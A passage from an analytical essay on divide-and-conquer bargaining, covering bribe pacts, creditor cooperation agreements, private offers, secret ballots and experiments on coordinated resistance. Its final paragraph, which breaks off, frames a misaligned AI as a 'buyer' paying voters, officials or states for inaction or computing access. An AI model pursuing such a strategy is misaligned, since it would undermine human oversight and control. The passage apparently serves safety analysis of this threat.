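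A ban on bribes is a binding pact that legislators make before any particular offer arrives and that the state enforces. Rasmusen and Ramseyer suggest heavy penalties for lobbyists who pay bribes. Penalties for legislators who take bribes raise the price they demand, much as punishment by constituents does. For example, a $100 fine with a one in ten chance of detection adds about $10 to that price.

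A simpler explanation for bans is that voters dislike corruption. Rasmusen and Ramseyer reply that legislators could satisfy voters by passing a ban and making sure nobody enforced it. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that fear of selling too cheaply motivates real bans. Rasmusen and Ramseyer also note that legislators might accept whatever voters gave them for passing a ban and then repeal it. A lobbyist might even buy the repeal, since that is also decided by majority vote.

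### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose each of the 100 customers in the earlier example leaves a deposit with a trustee and loses it if they sign with the buyer. (This pact is not from the papers.) The buyer gains $1,000 if it succeeds and must pay each signer at least the deposit. If it needs K signatures, it can't profit once the deposit exceeds $1,000/K.

| Signatures needed out of 100 | Deposit above which the buyer can't profit | Total held by the trustee |
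|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100.00 | $10,000 |
| 51 | $19.61 | $1,961 |
| 71 | $14.08 | $1,408 |
| 72 | $13.89 | $1,389 |
| 94 | $10.64 | $1,064 |

Low thresholds need stronger pacts, because the buyer can spend its money on fewer targets. For thresholds up to 71, the deposit must be larger than the $14 loss it prevents. A customer that keeps its promise gets its deposit back, so a pact that works costs little. But some customers may not want to risk $19.61 to protect $14, especially if they don't fully trust the trustee.

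The deposit does not depend on the size of the group if the required share stays the same. At 51 percent, the deposit is the buyer's $10 gain per target divided by 0.51, whether there are 100 targets or 10,000. Large groups have difficulty getting everyone to join and monitoring them all.

Communication among targets can reduce the deposit they need against some buyers. If the buyer makes all its offers at once and pays each target only for its own answer, coordinated targets already demand $14. A deposit of about $5.61 is then enough to make the deal unprofitable at a threshold of 51, and targets need no deposit at thresholds of 72 or more.

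### Lenders who promise not to deal alone

American corporate lenders have recently made many binding pacts. When several lenders share a loan, the borrower can often change some of its terms with the consent of those who hold a majority of the debt. SIFMA's *Memorandum of Amici Curiae* (2026), a court brief that five finance industry groups filed in defense of the pacts, describes how a borrower can exploit this.

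In the brief's example, a company owes $100 million but is worth $50 million. It offers the holders of 51 percent of the debt $50 million in new debt with first claim on the company, and they vote for the changes that allow it. Their old claims were worth just over $25 million and the new ones are worth $50 million, while the holders of the other 49 percent get nothing. When the mattress maker Serta did a similar deal, the lenders who took part stood to recover 79.5 percent of their claims, and the other lenders 1.5 percent.

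The lenders in the majority gain from the deal, unlike customers who sign penny contracts. But a lender that refuses risks ending up in the minority, so the borrower can play the lenders off against one another. The brief cites a count of 8 such deals in 2022, 49 in 2024 and 47 in 2025.

Lenders responded with "cooperation agreements", in which each member typically promises not to negotiate or join any deal with the borrower unless a specified share of the group supports it. In a brief, SIFMA argues that these agreements help borrowers too, because lenders offer better terms when they don't fear exclusion. That is plausible, but SIFMA represents lenders.

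### Outsiders, leaders and second thoughts

Targets that stay outside a pact weaken it considerably. In the deposit example with a threshold of 51, suppose 20 customers don't join. The buyer may get their signatures for pennies and then needs only 31 members, so the deposit must rise from $19.61 to $32.26. If 51 stay out, no deposit is large enough. Yet each customer has a reason to stay out, because they benefit if the pact holds and can still sell if it fails.

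According to a 2023 Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable summary of research on creditor pacts, free riding is one obstacle, and borrowers have many ways to split a group. Even so, lenders have organized on a large scale. The parent of the satellite broadcaster DISH DBS agreed to sell the business on condition that its creditors accept a $1.6 billion loss. Holders of close to 80 percent of DISH DBS's bonds then renewed their pact, ION Analytics reports. Members of such pacts can usually sell their debt only to a buyer who also joins, which makes the pact harder to escape but may lower the debt's price.

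Organizers can also pressure outsiders. Zhang's *Co-Ops Continue to Coalesce Despite Altice USA Litigation* describes a pact among creditors of the chemical company Tronox that was open to all the company's term lenders and secured noteholders but gave them only 10 business days to join as initial parties. Such pressure can turn a defensive pact into a way for some targets to gain at the expense of others. Basu's *Cooperation Pacts Are Giving Some Creditors a Leg Up* (2025) reported that a clause in some agreements was creating large divides between creditors.

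A group might avoid these problems by letting one member decide for everyone. Rasmusen and Ramseyer describe a party leader who acts as "cartel ringmaster", taking the bribes and deciding which statutes pass. If the 100 customers appointed such a leader and made sure any payment was shared equally, the leader would refuse anything below $1,400 and the buyer would give up. But Rasmusen and Ramseyer recognize that a leader would be tempted to withhold the proceeds. If the leader could secretly keep the money, a little over $14 would cover the leader's own loss and deliver all 100 signatures.

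Even an honest leader may sell votes. Rasmusen and Ramseyer cite an estimate that members of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party, which had disciplined factions, received $2.5 billion in payoffs between 1966 and 1975. Such organization may get legislators a better price, but it doesn't protect the public from the laws they sell.

The buyer can also corrupt whoever enforces the pact, including a judge. In the 1930s the American judge Martin Manton repeatedly took large sums from litigants. A few days before hearing a case over $10 million in bonuses at American Tobacco, Manton asked a partner in the company's law firm for a $250,000 loan. The partner provided it and never demanded repayment.

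Members of a pact may also agree to cancel its penalties after some of them have sold. Once the buyer has enough signatures, collecting the penalties no longer prevents the harm. If the forfeited deposits would go to a charity, the sellers could pay the remaining members a little to cancel the penalties, and everyone in the group would be better off. Targets that foresee this have less reason to fear the penalties. Dal Bó's version is harder to cancel because the no voters collect the money and would have to be persuaded to give it up.

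The buyer might not need to wait for that. If a majority of the members can dissolve the pact, the buyer can use conditional offers to buy that vote very cheaply. Creditor pacts may be open to a similar attack, because they allow deals that a specified share of members supports. These pacts also expire. Zhang reports that lenders to the outsourcing company Foundever were discussing a new pact because their existing one was about to run out.

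### When the law forbids the pact

Competitors that agree not to deal separately with a customer or supplier look much like a cartel. In November 2025 the cable company Altice USA, which had just renamed itself Optimum, sued several of its lenders under antitrust law. It had $26 billion of debt. It alleged that the lenders' agreement bound "nearly every creditor holding Optimum's debt" and had shut the company out of the American credit market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altice USA Sues Apollo, Ares, BlackRock Over Cooperation Pact* (2025).

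Hogan Lovells' *Cooperation agreements under fire* explains that Optimum's loan terms had allowed it to treat lenders unequally with majority consent. The company could therefore argue that the pact took away an option its lenders had accepted when they made the loans. *Why Lender Co-Op Agreements Should Withstand US Antitrust Scrutiny*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, notes borrowers' complaint that such pacts make it hard to "divide and conquer" their creditors, which is why lenders sign them.

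SIFMA defends the lenders by citing a 2005 appeals court decision, which held that cooperation among creditors to collect what they are due under competitively negotiated contracts isn't an antitrust concern. This argument seems strongest for existing debts. Optimum also complained that the pact stopped members from individually offering it new credit, and lenders normally compete over new loans. Competing firms with no shared debt to collect, including AI companies, would have a harder time using this defense.

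The courts may not settle the question in this case. Hearn (2026), in *Debt-Plagued ISP Optimum Close to Handing the Keys to Lenders, Resolving Litigation*, reported in October that Optimum was close to a deal that would give its lenders control of the company and end the lawsuit. The pact may have helped the lenders get this deal, though they might have gained control of a company with so much debt anyway.

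Borrowers have also tried to rule out pacts before lenders can form them. Octus' *Covenants 101* describes proposed loan terms that would prohibit cooperation agreements or take away the votes of lenders who join one. No completed deal had included such terms when Octus wrote. A buyer that writes the original contract may still be able to weaken the targets' ability to coordinate years before it needs their consent.

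### One representative or a higher threshold

Exclusive representation deals with outsiders by giving one agent the sole right to bargain for the whole group. Under American labor law, for example, a union chosen by a majority of workers bargains for everyone in the workplace unit, including workers who didn't join. The buyer can no longer collect cheap signatures from nonmembers. The agent could still sell out the group, so the members may want to approve any deal themselves. But if a simple majority can approve it, the buyer can try to buy that majority.

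The group can instead raise the threshold. Dal Bó considers a committee that can switch to unanimity after hearing the buyer's offers. The vote on switching must be secret, or the buyer could buy it the same way as the main vote. The buyer can then no longer get the committee's approval for nothing, because its members would switch to unanimity and reject the proposal.

The option helps more when fewer votes are needed to use it. If all three neighbors must agree to switch to unanimity, the developer can prevent it by paying one of them $14. If two votes are enough, the developer has to pay two neighbors a total of $28, which it can still afford. The price reaches $42 and stops the sale only if any one neighbor can demand unanimity. With 100 voters who each lose $14 and a buyer that gains $1,000, Dal Bó's formula implies that the buyer gives up only if 29 or fewer votes are enough to switch.

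Such an easy switch would let a small minority impose unanimity on any proposal and then veto it, even one that would benefit the group. Dal Bó offers a less drastic solution for groups in which some members won't take bribes. If 10 of 100 voters are incorruptible, a threshold of 91 votes gives them a veto, and even at 90 the buyer needs all the others.

A higher threshold also has to cover every way to reach the same result. Shared corporate loans already require unanimous consent to change their core economic terms. In SIFMA's example, the borrower needed only 51 percent because it changed the rules on new borrowing instead of those terms.

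## What each side can see and how fast each can act

A buyer often has good reason to keep its offers private, especially if they are illegal. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, find that a buyer can no longer divide and conquer when each target sees only its own offer, at least if the targets hold either of two common kinds of belief about the offers they cannot see. Segal and Whinston had believed that private offers would change little in their result on discriminatory offers.

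### Offers that only the recipient sees

In the example of A, B and C, the buyer needs two signatures on exclusive contracts, and each target loses $14 if the buyer gets them. Suppose everyone expects the buyer to offer $14 each to A and B and nothing to C. If the offers are private, the buyer can change one of them without the other targets noticing. Whether this is profitable depends on what a target concludes from an unexpected offer.

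When a target with *passive* beliefs gets an unexpected offer, it assumes that the others still got the offers it expected. If the buyer secretly offers C a penny, C continues to believe that A and B have $14 each and will sign. C expects the rival to stay out whether or not C signs, so it takes the penny. The buyer then needs only one more signature, so it pays A $14 and B nothing, for a total of $14.01 instead of $28. With 100 targets and a threshold of 51, it could sign the 49 unpaid targets for a penny each and pay only two in full, for a total of $28.49 instead of $714. The original plan can't be an equilibrium, because the buyer would always abandon it.

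Passive beliefs may seem naive, since C never asks why its offer changed. A target with *wary* beliefs assumes that the buyer chose the other offers to earn as much as possible, given the offer this target received. In the 2015 slides for the paper, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer show that the plan also fails under wary beliefs. The plan works only if every target would refuse anything below $14, since otherwise the buyer would get some signatures for less. But if C unexpectedly gets an offer of $5, it reasons that the buyer expects it to refuse and must therefore be paying A and B in full. The rival will then stay out whatever C does, so C should take the $5, which contradicts the assumption that it would refuse.

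The plan survives under some other beliefs. If C assumes everyone got the same surprising offer, it expects A and B to refuse $5, so it refuses too. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer consider such beliefs unrealistic because C has to think the buyer either made poor offers or misjudged which ones the targets would accept. This may be too strict, since a customer who receives an odd form letter could reasonably assume everyone else got it too.

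The disagreement with Segal and Whinston is therefore about what targets infer from an unexpected offer, which the usual definition of equilibrium for such games doesn't specify. A high enough offer works whatever they infer. If the buyer secretly offers A and B a few cents more than $14, both will sign regardless of what they believe about the others. Dal Bó relies on the same point in assuming that each voter sees only its own offer, because a promise that makes yes the better vote in every case works even if the voter knows nothing about the other promises.

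Private offers don't protect targets that fail to coordinate. Whatever the targets believe, there are equilibria in which more of them sign than the buyer needs and the buyer pays nothing. Privacy even lowers the price in these cases. With public offers, shared expectations could keep the price at, say, $6 each. With private offers, the buyer could secretly withdraw any one of those payments, because it would still have enough signatures if that target refused.

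If the targets can coordinate, they will reject the free deal. But the buyer won't stay away, because secretly paying A and B a little over $14 each would earn it almost $2. Neither staying away nor paying $28 is then a stable plan, so the outcome is hard to predict. The targets could also show one another their offers, which would bring back the case where offers are public.

A buyer that wants to divide and conquer may therefore prefer to limit its own freedom. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer suggest that it could make a binding public announcement or set clear rules about who is entitled to compensation, based for example on how much a customer buys. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, extend the result for passive beliefs to other settings, including labor relations, settlement negotiations and the adoption of new platforms. They say less about private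 offers made in sequence, because it is hard to decide what a target should believe after a surprise partway through.

### One offer for everyone

Requiring the buyer to make every target the same offer doesn't by itself prevent the penny deal. If the targets can also communicate, this rule prevents any harmful deal with identical targets, provided that the buyer makes its offers all at once and pays each target only for its own answer (Segal and Whinston, Proposition 2).

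Without those conditions, the buyer can treat everyone alike and still win. Dal Bó's developer makes every neighbor the same conditional promise. A seller that needs 51 of 100 customers could likewise offer $14.01 to each of the first 51 who sign. If fewer than 51 others sign, a signer gets full compensation. If 51 or more others sign, the rival will stay out anyway, and signing gives the customer a chance of being paid. Everyone signs, and the seller spends $714.51, almost exactly what it would have spent on openly unequal offers. An effective rule therefore has to forbid payments that depend on what the other targets do.

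It also has to cover offers made at different times. The buyer that approached A, B and C in order got A's signature for a penny because it could have paid B and C $14 each if A had refused. If the buyer had to extend any improved offer to everyone, including those who had already answered, raising its offer to $14 would cost $42. That is more than the $30 it stands to gain, so A could safely refuse the penny.

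To enforce such a rule, somebody has to see all the payments. A court or competition authority could demand the contracts, but perhaps only after the rival had given up. The targets might do better if each contract entitled the signer to the best terms the buyer gave anyone, because every signer would then have a reason to look for hidden payments and claim the difference. But the buyer has little reason to offer such a clause and may demand confidentiality instead. The clause would be unenforceable for bribes, since nobody can sue a briber for paying colleagues more.

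### Whether votes should be secret

A secret ballot raises the buyer's costs because the buyer can't reward decisive votes, but it also keeps constituents from seeing how their representatives voted.

Dal Bó compares the two effects for a committee of three. Each member loses L if a bad proposal passes, and a member who is removed from office loses a further a. When votes are public, constituents dismiss the members who voted yes. When votes are secret, constituents know only that a majority took bribes. Dal Bó assumes that they then dismiss the whole committee, because any member is now more likely to be corrupt than a citizen chosen at random. The buyer pays the smaller of 3a and 2(L + a) if votes are public, the same formula as for the neighbors' pact, and always pays 2(L + a) if they are secret.

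Secrecy makes the committee more expensive to buy when 2(L + a) > 3a, or equivalently when a < 2L. The table assumes a loss of $14 from the proposal. Its last column, which isn't part of Dal Bó's analysis, shows what happens if secrecy leads constituents to dismiss nobody.

| Cost of losing office | Public votes | Secret votes, everyone dismissed | Secret votes, nobody dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
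| $0 | A few cents | $28 | $28 |
| $5 | $15 | $38 | $28 |
| $20 | $60 | $68 | $28 |
| $30 | $88 | $88 | $28 |

The first row fits a general election. Voters represent only themselves and have no office to lose, so Dal Bó recommends secret ballots. Legislators have more to lose, but under Dal Bó's assumptions, public voting never makes them more expensive to buy than secret voting. The argument for roll calls is that they let constituents remove the members who sold their votes and keep the others, so the legislature becomes more honest over time.

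The last column suggests a more direct argument for public voting. When constituents can't tell who was responsible, they may be reluctant to dismiss a whole legislature, including members who voted no. If they dismiss nobody, a secret vote costs the buyer $28 no matter how much the members value their seats. Public voting then protects better against buying once losing office costs a member more than about $9.33.

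Dal Bó also applies the model to central banks. When he wrote, votes were secret at the Bundesbank and the European Central Bank, whose board members represent regions or countries, and public at the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve. He thinks this pattern makes sense, because secrecy protects members from regional pressure at the banks where that pressure is a problem. But five banks are a weak test of the model, and they differ in many other ways.

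A ballot also has to be secret from the buyer. If a spy reports the votes, the buyer can reward decisive ones while constituents still can't see how anyone voted, so public voting would be better. In a large election, the buyer can see the overall vote shares. Dal Bó found that complicated payments based on those shares could in theory win an election for almost nothing, but the buyer would have to advertise the bribes widely, and voters could disrupt the scheme by choosing at random.

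### Targets with a veto

A target with a veto can always demand full compensation. In their work on customers of different sizes, Chen and Zápal show that this may not help the other targets.

Suppose customer A has size 1 and customer B has size 2. If the rival stays out, the seller gains $10 and the customer loses $14 for each unit of size. The rival will enter if B is free to buy from it, so the seller needs B's agreement to keep it out. If the seller makes its offers simultaneously, it pays B $28 and A nothing, keeps the rival out and earns a net $2.

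If the seller can make its offers in order, it first offers A a penny. If A refused, the seller would pay B $28 to gain $30, the rival would stay out, and A would face the monopoly price anyway, so A signs. The seller now has A's $10. Signing B as well would cost $28 and add only $20, so the seller stops, and the rival enters and serves B. The seller earns $9.99, while A loses $14 with almost no compensation.

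With identical targets, offers made in sequence never make entry more likely than simultaneous ones. Here they let the rival in, and nobody does worse than under simultaneous offers. But a court that asked only whether the contracts had kept the rival out could easily miss A's loss. Chen and Zápal find that, in general, when some customers have a veto and the seller's gain per unit is high enough, the customers without a veto sign without being paid, those with one don't sign, and the rival enters.

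The result depends on the contract harming A even though the seller never gets B. In a vote, A's yes would be useless to the buyer unless the proposal passed, so the buyer would also pay B its $28. If the buyer couldn't afford that, the proposal would fail and A would lose nothing. So a veto gives the other targets some protection in a vote that it doesn't give them when they sign contracts.

Differences in size can also make a refusal useful to the seller. In another of Chen and Zápal's examples, the seller can keep a rival out by signing either one large customer or two small ones. After one small customer refuses an offer, the other signs for nothing, because if it refused too, the seller would pay the large customer in full and still keep the rival out. Chen and Zápal suggest that this could help explain why some retailers turned down exclusive contracts with Norway's postal service.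 The retailers may have had simpler reasons, but a seller's plan may still be working after a few customers refuse.

### Who can act first

Targets often have to organize one at a time, while the other side watches. Jehiel and Leduc (2025), in *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions*, model this problem with a government that punishes people instead of paying them. Activists get chances to join a movement at random moments, and joining is worthwhile only if enough others do. The government also gets chances to act at random moments, and each time it can punish one randomly chosen member, until its budget runs out.

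If the government reacts slowly enough and the activists' opportunities to join come quickly, everyone joins in every equilibrium. The first members know that joining will encourage the next ones, and that by the time the government reacts, the risk will be spread over many people.

A fast government can punish a new member before anyone else joins. But if it can punish only one person, it may not want to punish the first member, because everyone else could then join safely. Suppose punishment does 100 units of harm to an activist, and belonging to a movement that everyone joins is worth 30. Once there are three members, a fourth faces a one in four chance of punishment, an expected harm of 25, and joins. The government therefore can't stop the movement once a third member joins, so it has no reason to wait and will use its punishment then. The third member would face a one in three chance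 of punishment, an expected harm of about 33, so the third activist stays out.

The movement can never have more than two members. If it needs at least three to be worthwhile, nobody joins, even though the government can punish only one person. If 100 activists had to decide simultaneously, the government would need to be able to punish more than 30 of them to rule out an equilibrium in which everyone joins.

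In the 2024 version of the paper, Jehiel and Leduc concluded that a fast enough opponent deters everyone, whatever its budget. They corrected this in the later version, because the opponent may prefer to save its punishment. Harsher punishment can therefore backfire. If the punishment were 200 instead of 100, it would still deter a sixth member, so the government could wait to use it, and as many as five people might then join.

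The activists' behavior also depends on whether they can see how large the movement is. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) models a government that can act immediately after each activist, but only once. If everyone can see the movement's size, the threat of punishment still limits its growth. If only the government can see it, the government may delay, hoping activists will think the movement is still small, and nearly everyone may end up joining. The government would do better if the activists knew the true size, but they would have to learn it from a source the government doesn't control.

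These results don't carry over directly to a buyer, because a punisher spends nothing on a threat that people obey, while a buyer must pay for each ordinary bribe that people accept. The threat of one punishment can hold back a whole group, but a $14 payment buys only one signature. The closest equivalent is a payment that the buyer promises but never expects to make, such as Dal Bó's reward for a decisive vote. Punishment also becomes less frightening as a movement grows, whereas $14 is worth the same to a member of a pact of any size.

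Organizing slowly is dangerous here too. If a buyer needs 51 of 100 customers, a pact to refuse can stop it only once 50 have joined. While the pact has 10 members, the buyer can get all 51 signatures from the other 90, perhaps with offers that expire before more of them can join. If the buyer moves more slowly, the pact may be complete first. The customers could protect themselves by joining in secret, or by making promises that take effect only when 50 have signed. Jehiel and Leduc similarly note that collective action can succeed against a fast opponent if people decide jointly or the opponent can't observe their decisions separately.

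Speed matters much less if the government can identify the first person to join and commit to punishing them. Nobody then wants to go first, even if the punishment comes late. A buyer might copy this by announcing that whoever organizes a pact will be among the targets it doesn't pay. The method is less reliable against people who don't care about the consequences. In Jehiel and Leduc's model, activists who don't fear punishment join anyway and use up the government's budget, so the others can then join safely.

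Targets may also fail to organize even if no one interferes. Battaglini and Palfrey's *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* studies groups whose members don't know how much of a burden taking part would be for the others. Each member has a reason to wait and see who else commits, so whether a group of limited size succeeds depends on chance.

An opponent can encourage this waiting by acting slowly. Sellars (2026) argues in *Demobilization Through Inaction* that authorities can defuse a movement by leaving open the possibility of eventually meeting its demands through official channels, because people then can't tell whether more radical action is necessary. A buyer that keeps hinting at a better offer could give its targets a similar reason to put off forming a pact.

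## What experiments show when targets can talk

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities*, tested whether customers keep an agreement to refuse exclusive contracts when nobody enforces it. Each group had a seller and two customers. One signature was enough to keep out a rival seller, so the customers could protect themselves only if both refused. The seller made offers, and the customers then answered simultaneously.

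In some sessions the seller had to offer both customers the same amount, and in others it could offer them different amounts. Landeo and Spier also varied whether the customers could tell each other their plans, which weren't binding, before answering the seller.

### Equal and unequal offers

When the seller had to make equal offers, exclusion was less likely if customers could message each other. The effect fell short of Segal and Whinston's theory, which predicts that coordinated customers will defeat every equal offer the seller can afford. Boone and colleagues, describing Landeo and Spier's results, write that customers who could talk managed to refuse together "reasonably well".

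Sellers also made more generous offers when the customers could talk. The extra money would be wasted on customers who fully trusted each other, so the sellers may have been betting that the agreements wouldn't always hold.

Letting sellers make unequal offers raised the exclusion rate only when customers could talk. Sellers were also more likely to divide and conquer in those sessions, paying one customer well and the other little.

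Boone and colleagues' own experiment suggests why. Their customers couldn't send messages, and sellers earned an average of 119 points a round when they divided and conquered, compared with 183 when they made other unequal offers. Fully compensating one customer was expensive, and sellers usually earned more by offering both a moderate amount and hoping that they wouldn't both refuse. That gamble is less attractive when customers can talk, so sellers have more reason to pay one customer in full. This fits the prediction that coordination raises the price of consent but doesn't stop a buyer who can make different offers to different targets.

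The evidence on private offers is less clear. Landeo and Spier reported in a 2008 working paper that secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude the rival profitably. When Boone and colleagues hid each customer's offer from the other, the exclusion rate hardly changed, and successful sellers paid less than they did with equal offers.

In *An experimental study of exclusive contracts*, Smith (2011) varied the number of customers and the threshold, meaning the fraction of them who had to sign for exclusion to succeed, while keeping the offers equal. The number of customers had no significant effect on exclusion. Exclusion was less likely when the threshold was higher and when customers could exchange non-binding messages. In Segal and Whinston's theory, the threshold makes no difference to coordinated customers who all get the same offer, so Smith's result is easier to explain if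 customers coordinate imperfectly.

The rival can help too. In Landeo and Spier (2012), *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, a fourth participant played the rival and earned money only if both customers refused. The rival made no decisions about the contracts, but in some sessions could write to both customers after they saw their offers. These messages made exclusion less likely and led sellers to offer more.

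### How cheap is consent when targets can't talk?

In the laboratory, consent was expensive even when targets couldn't talk to each other. Talk therefore had less room to raise the price than if those targets had sold their consent for a penny.

In Boone and colleagues' sessions with equal offers, where each customer stood to lose 335 points if the rival stayed out, sellers offered 194 points on average. The customers' answers depended heavily on the amount:

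| Payment offered to each customer | Share of customers who signed |
|---|---|
| 0–35 points | 0% |
| 36–135 points | 5% |
| 136–235 points | 36% |
| 236–335 points | 48% |

Very few offers fell in the two lowest rows, so those percentages are rough. But successful sellers paid 286 points in total, about 85 percent of the 336 needed to compensate one customer in full.

Even so, the seller kept the rival out in just over half the rounds, although two customers who trusted each other could have stopped it every time. So in this experiment, being unable to talk hurt customers mainly by letting the seller keep the rival out, and much less by lowering the price the seller paid.

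### When one target profits from the harm

In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) study a game that is harder for targets. A leader, who acts as the buyer, can take money from one of two responders and give some of it to the other. The leader fails only if both responders resist, and a responder who resists loses one point whether or not the resistance works.

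| Outcome | Leader | Victim | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader leaves both alone | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Leader takes from one, and neither resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Leader takes from one, and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The beneficiary is much like a customer whom the buyer has offered slightly more than full compensation. It gets 9 points by giving in and 7 by resisting, so a self-interested beneficiary would break any promise to resist. The victim, knowing this, would give in too. The outcome in which both give in is therefore coalition-proof, and messages shouldn't change it.

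The leader could also take from both responders and keep everything, which left the leader with 12 points and each responder with 2. This is close to getting everyone's consent without paying anyone. Resisting together would have given each responder 7 points, so an agreement to resist was self-enforcing. Nearly half of the attempts to take from both came in the first 10 rounds, and both responders resisted in 69 percent of those early attempts. After that, leaders who took anything almost always paid one responder to go along.

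Cason and Mui analyzed data from 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. In the sessions with communication, each responder could privately signal to the other whether it intended to resist. The leader knew about the signals but couldn't see them. The table covers the rounds after the first 20. It reports joint resistance as a share of the leaders' attempts to take from one responder and pay the other.

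| How long a group stayed together | Joint resistance without messages | Joint resistance with messages | Rounds in which leaders took money, without messages | Rounds in which leaders took money, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 7.1% | 14.8% | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| 8 rounds | 8.4% | 16.0% | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| A random number, 8 on average | 9.5% | 26.9% | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| 50 rounds | 14.0% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |

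Even in groups that met only once, messages roughly doubled the rate of joint resistance, though the rate varied from 1 to 43 percent between sessions.

Most of the effect came from the beneficiary's message. In groups that met once, joint resistance followed about 1 percent of the time when only the victim signaled an intention to resist, and 48 percent of the time when both signaled it. A purely self-interested beneficiary would have broken all of these agreements. In the groups that stayed together, 64 to 70 percent of such agreements held.

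A leader who leaves both responders alone gets 6 points, while one who tries to take from a responder gets 8 if it works and 0 if both resist. In a single round, taking therefore earns more on average unless more than a quarter of attempts meet joint resistance. When 14.8 percent do, taking earns about 6.8 points on average. Messages in one-round groups deterred some leaders, but a leader who cared only about average earnings would still have tried to take.

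When responders could write whatever they liked, joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent, Cason and Mui (2015) report in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*. At that rate, and with the payoffs above, a leader would average less than 3.4 points by taking. Free-form writing mattered more than having several chances to signal. Victims wrote sooner and more vigorously than beneficiaries, who were more likely to propose giving in.

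Coalition-proofness therefore predicts too much joint resistance in some cases and too little in others. When both targets gain by refusing, it predicts that their agreements will always hold, but some fail. When one target would gain by breaking the agreement, it predicts that the agreement will always fail, but joint resistance succeeded more often than not when targets could send free-form messages. Whether an agreement is self-enforcing still matters, but it predicts success less reliably than the theory implies.

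### Punishing the one who refuses

Rates of joint resistance were low in the longer-lasting groups partly because leaders often left responders alone after meeting resistance, so later attempts came disproportionately from groups that had failed to resist. In groups that stayed together for 50 rounds, messages raised joint resistance in the first round from 25 percent to about 81 percent.

Leaders also retaliated. Cason and Mui looked at groups that stayed together for eight rounds and whose leader kept taking money for most of the game. When the beneficiary alone had resisted in the first round, the leader switched to making that responder the victim in 8 of 9 cases. When both responders had resisted, the leader made the same switch in 10 of 13. A beneficiary who wanted to help the victim therefore risked losing more than the two points at stake in that round.

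To test whether this threat discouraged resistance, Cason and Mui reshuffled the responders' labels every round in some sessions, so that the leader couldn't tell which of them had resisted before. Beneficiaries resisted 30 percent of the time in these sessions, compared with 13 percent when labels stayed fixed, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. Joint resistance was 16 percent in comparable groups that kept their labels but could send messages. Each average comes from six sessions, so the comparison is rough, but hiding who had resisted may have helped at least as much as letting the responders talk.

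### Why people refuse

Self-interest can explain some refusals. A customer offered 194 points to sign an exclusive contract can expect to do better by refusing if it thinks there is more than a 58 percent chance that the other customer will refuse too, because it saves 335 points when both refuse. In Boone and colleagues' sessions with equal offers, customers refused 65 percent of the time, so a customer who cared only about money and estimated that rate correctly would also have refused.

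Self-interest doesn't explain why a beneficiary would give up two points to help defeat the leader. In Cason and Mui's formal model, some responders dislike seeing a leader profit from taking from others. But joint resistance also gives the victim five more points, so sympathy for the victim would produce the same behavior as anger at the leader. Cason and Mui note that their main results would follow from any motive that makes a beneficiary want the leader to fail.

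A similar motive may have affected customers who turned down full compensation. When Boone and colleagues let sellers make unequal simultaneous offers, customers accepted only 71 percent of payments above 335 points. Those who refused often lost little and gave the other customer a chance to avoid the loss. They may have refused out of fairness to the other customer or resentment of the seller.

The effect of promises is harder to assess. In Cason and Mui's account, messages work by showing the victim which beneficiaries already want to resist, and this gives the victim a reason to join them. As this account predicts, messages also reduced how often one responder paid to resist alone and failed. But free-form messages had a much larger effect than simple signals, which should be enough to reveal a willingness to resist. People may persuade one another when they can write freely, or feel more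 bound by a promise in their own words.

People may also refuse a small payment because they expect a share of what their consent is worth. Boone and colleagues considered this for sellers who approached customers in order. If the seller split the gain from each agreement equally with the customer, it would offer the first customer about 196 points, close to what sellers actually offered. It would also offer the second customer about 393 points after the first refused, but sellers offered only about 277, so equal sharing describes the second offers poorly.

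A sense of fairness can also help the buyer. In some of Landeo and Spier's sessions, a computer reproduced the pattern of offers that human sellers had made in earlier sessions, and the customers knew this. Customers who could talk were more likely to let the seller exclude the rival when a person had chosen the offers than when a computer made them. Landeo (2015), in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, suggests that a human seller prompts feelings of fairness and reciprocity, which make customers more willing to accept contracts they see as fair. Some customers may also have been reluctant to leave a person with nothing, since a human seller earned nothing if both customers refused. In the 2012 experiment, the same difference appeared even when a participant played the rival and stood to lose from exclusion.

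### Two or three students and a few dollars

These experiments used very small groups. With two customers, both have to refuse, which is demanding, but each needs to trust only one other person. If a buyer needs 51 of 100 signatures, only half the targets have to refuse, but they have to find one another and agree on who will hold out. Smith found that the number of customers made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show how well 100 targets would coordinate.

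The stakes were small too. Participants in Cason and Mui's sessions at Purdue typically earned between $25 and $40, so the two points that a beneficiary gave up by resisting were worth roughly 20 cents. More people might take the money if solidarity cost them a month's income. But the harm to the victim would also be larger, and people might be angrier at whoever caused it.

Participants were also mostly anonymous strangers. Colleagues or neighbors could draw on existing trust and would have to face one another afterward, which should make promises easier to keep. Customers that compete with one another might trust each other less. Many real targets are also organizations in which several people make each decision. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) provides some direct evidence on such targets, because groups made the decisions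 instead of individuals. Resistance and divide-and-conquer were as common as among individuals, and communication still helped deter the leaders.

In Boone and colleagues' test of ordered offers, the customers couldn't exchange messages, so the test can't show whether an agreement between them would have survived. The sellers were also students who were still learning the game. When they made public offers to customers in order, the cost of keeping the rival out fell significantly over the 20 rounds. A more experienced seller might pay less.

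## Human groups facing an AI as the buyer

A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with the interests of the people it affects, might be unable to get what it wants by force. It might then need some people to cooperate or at least do nothing. For example, it might need voters to leave a law unchanged, officials to approve a project, or states to give it access to computers. If it offered them something in return, it would be a buyer facing many targets.

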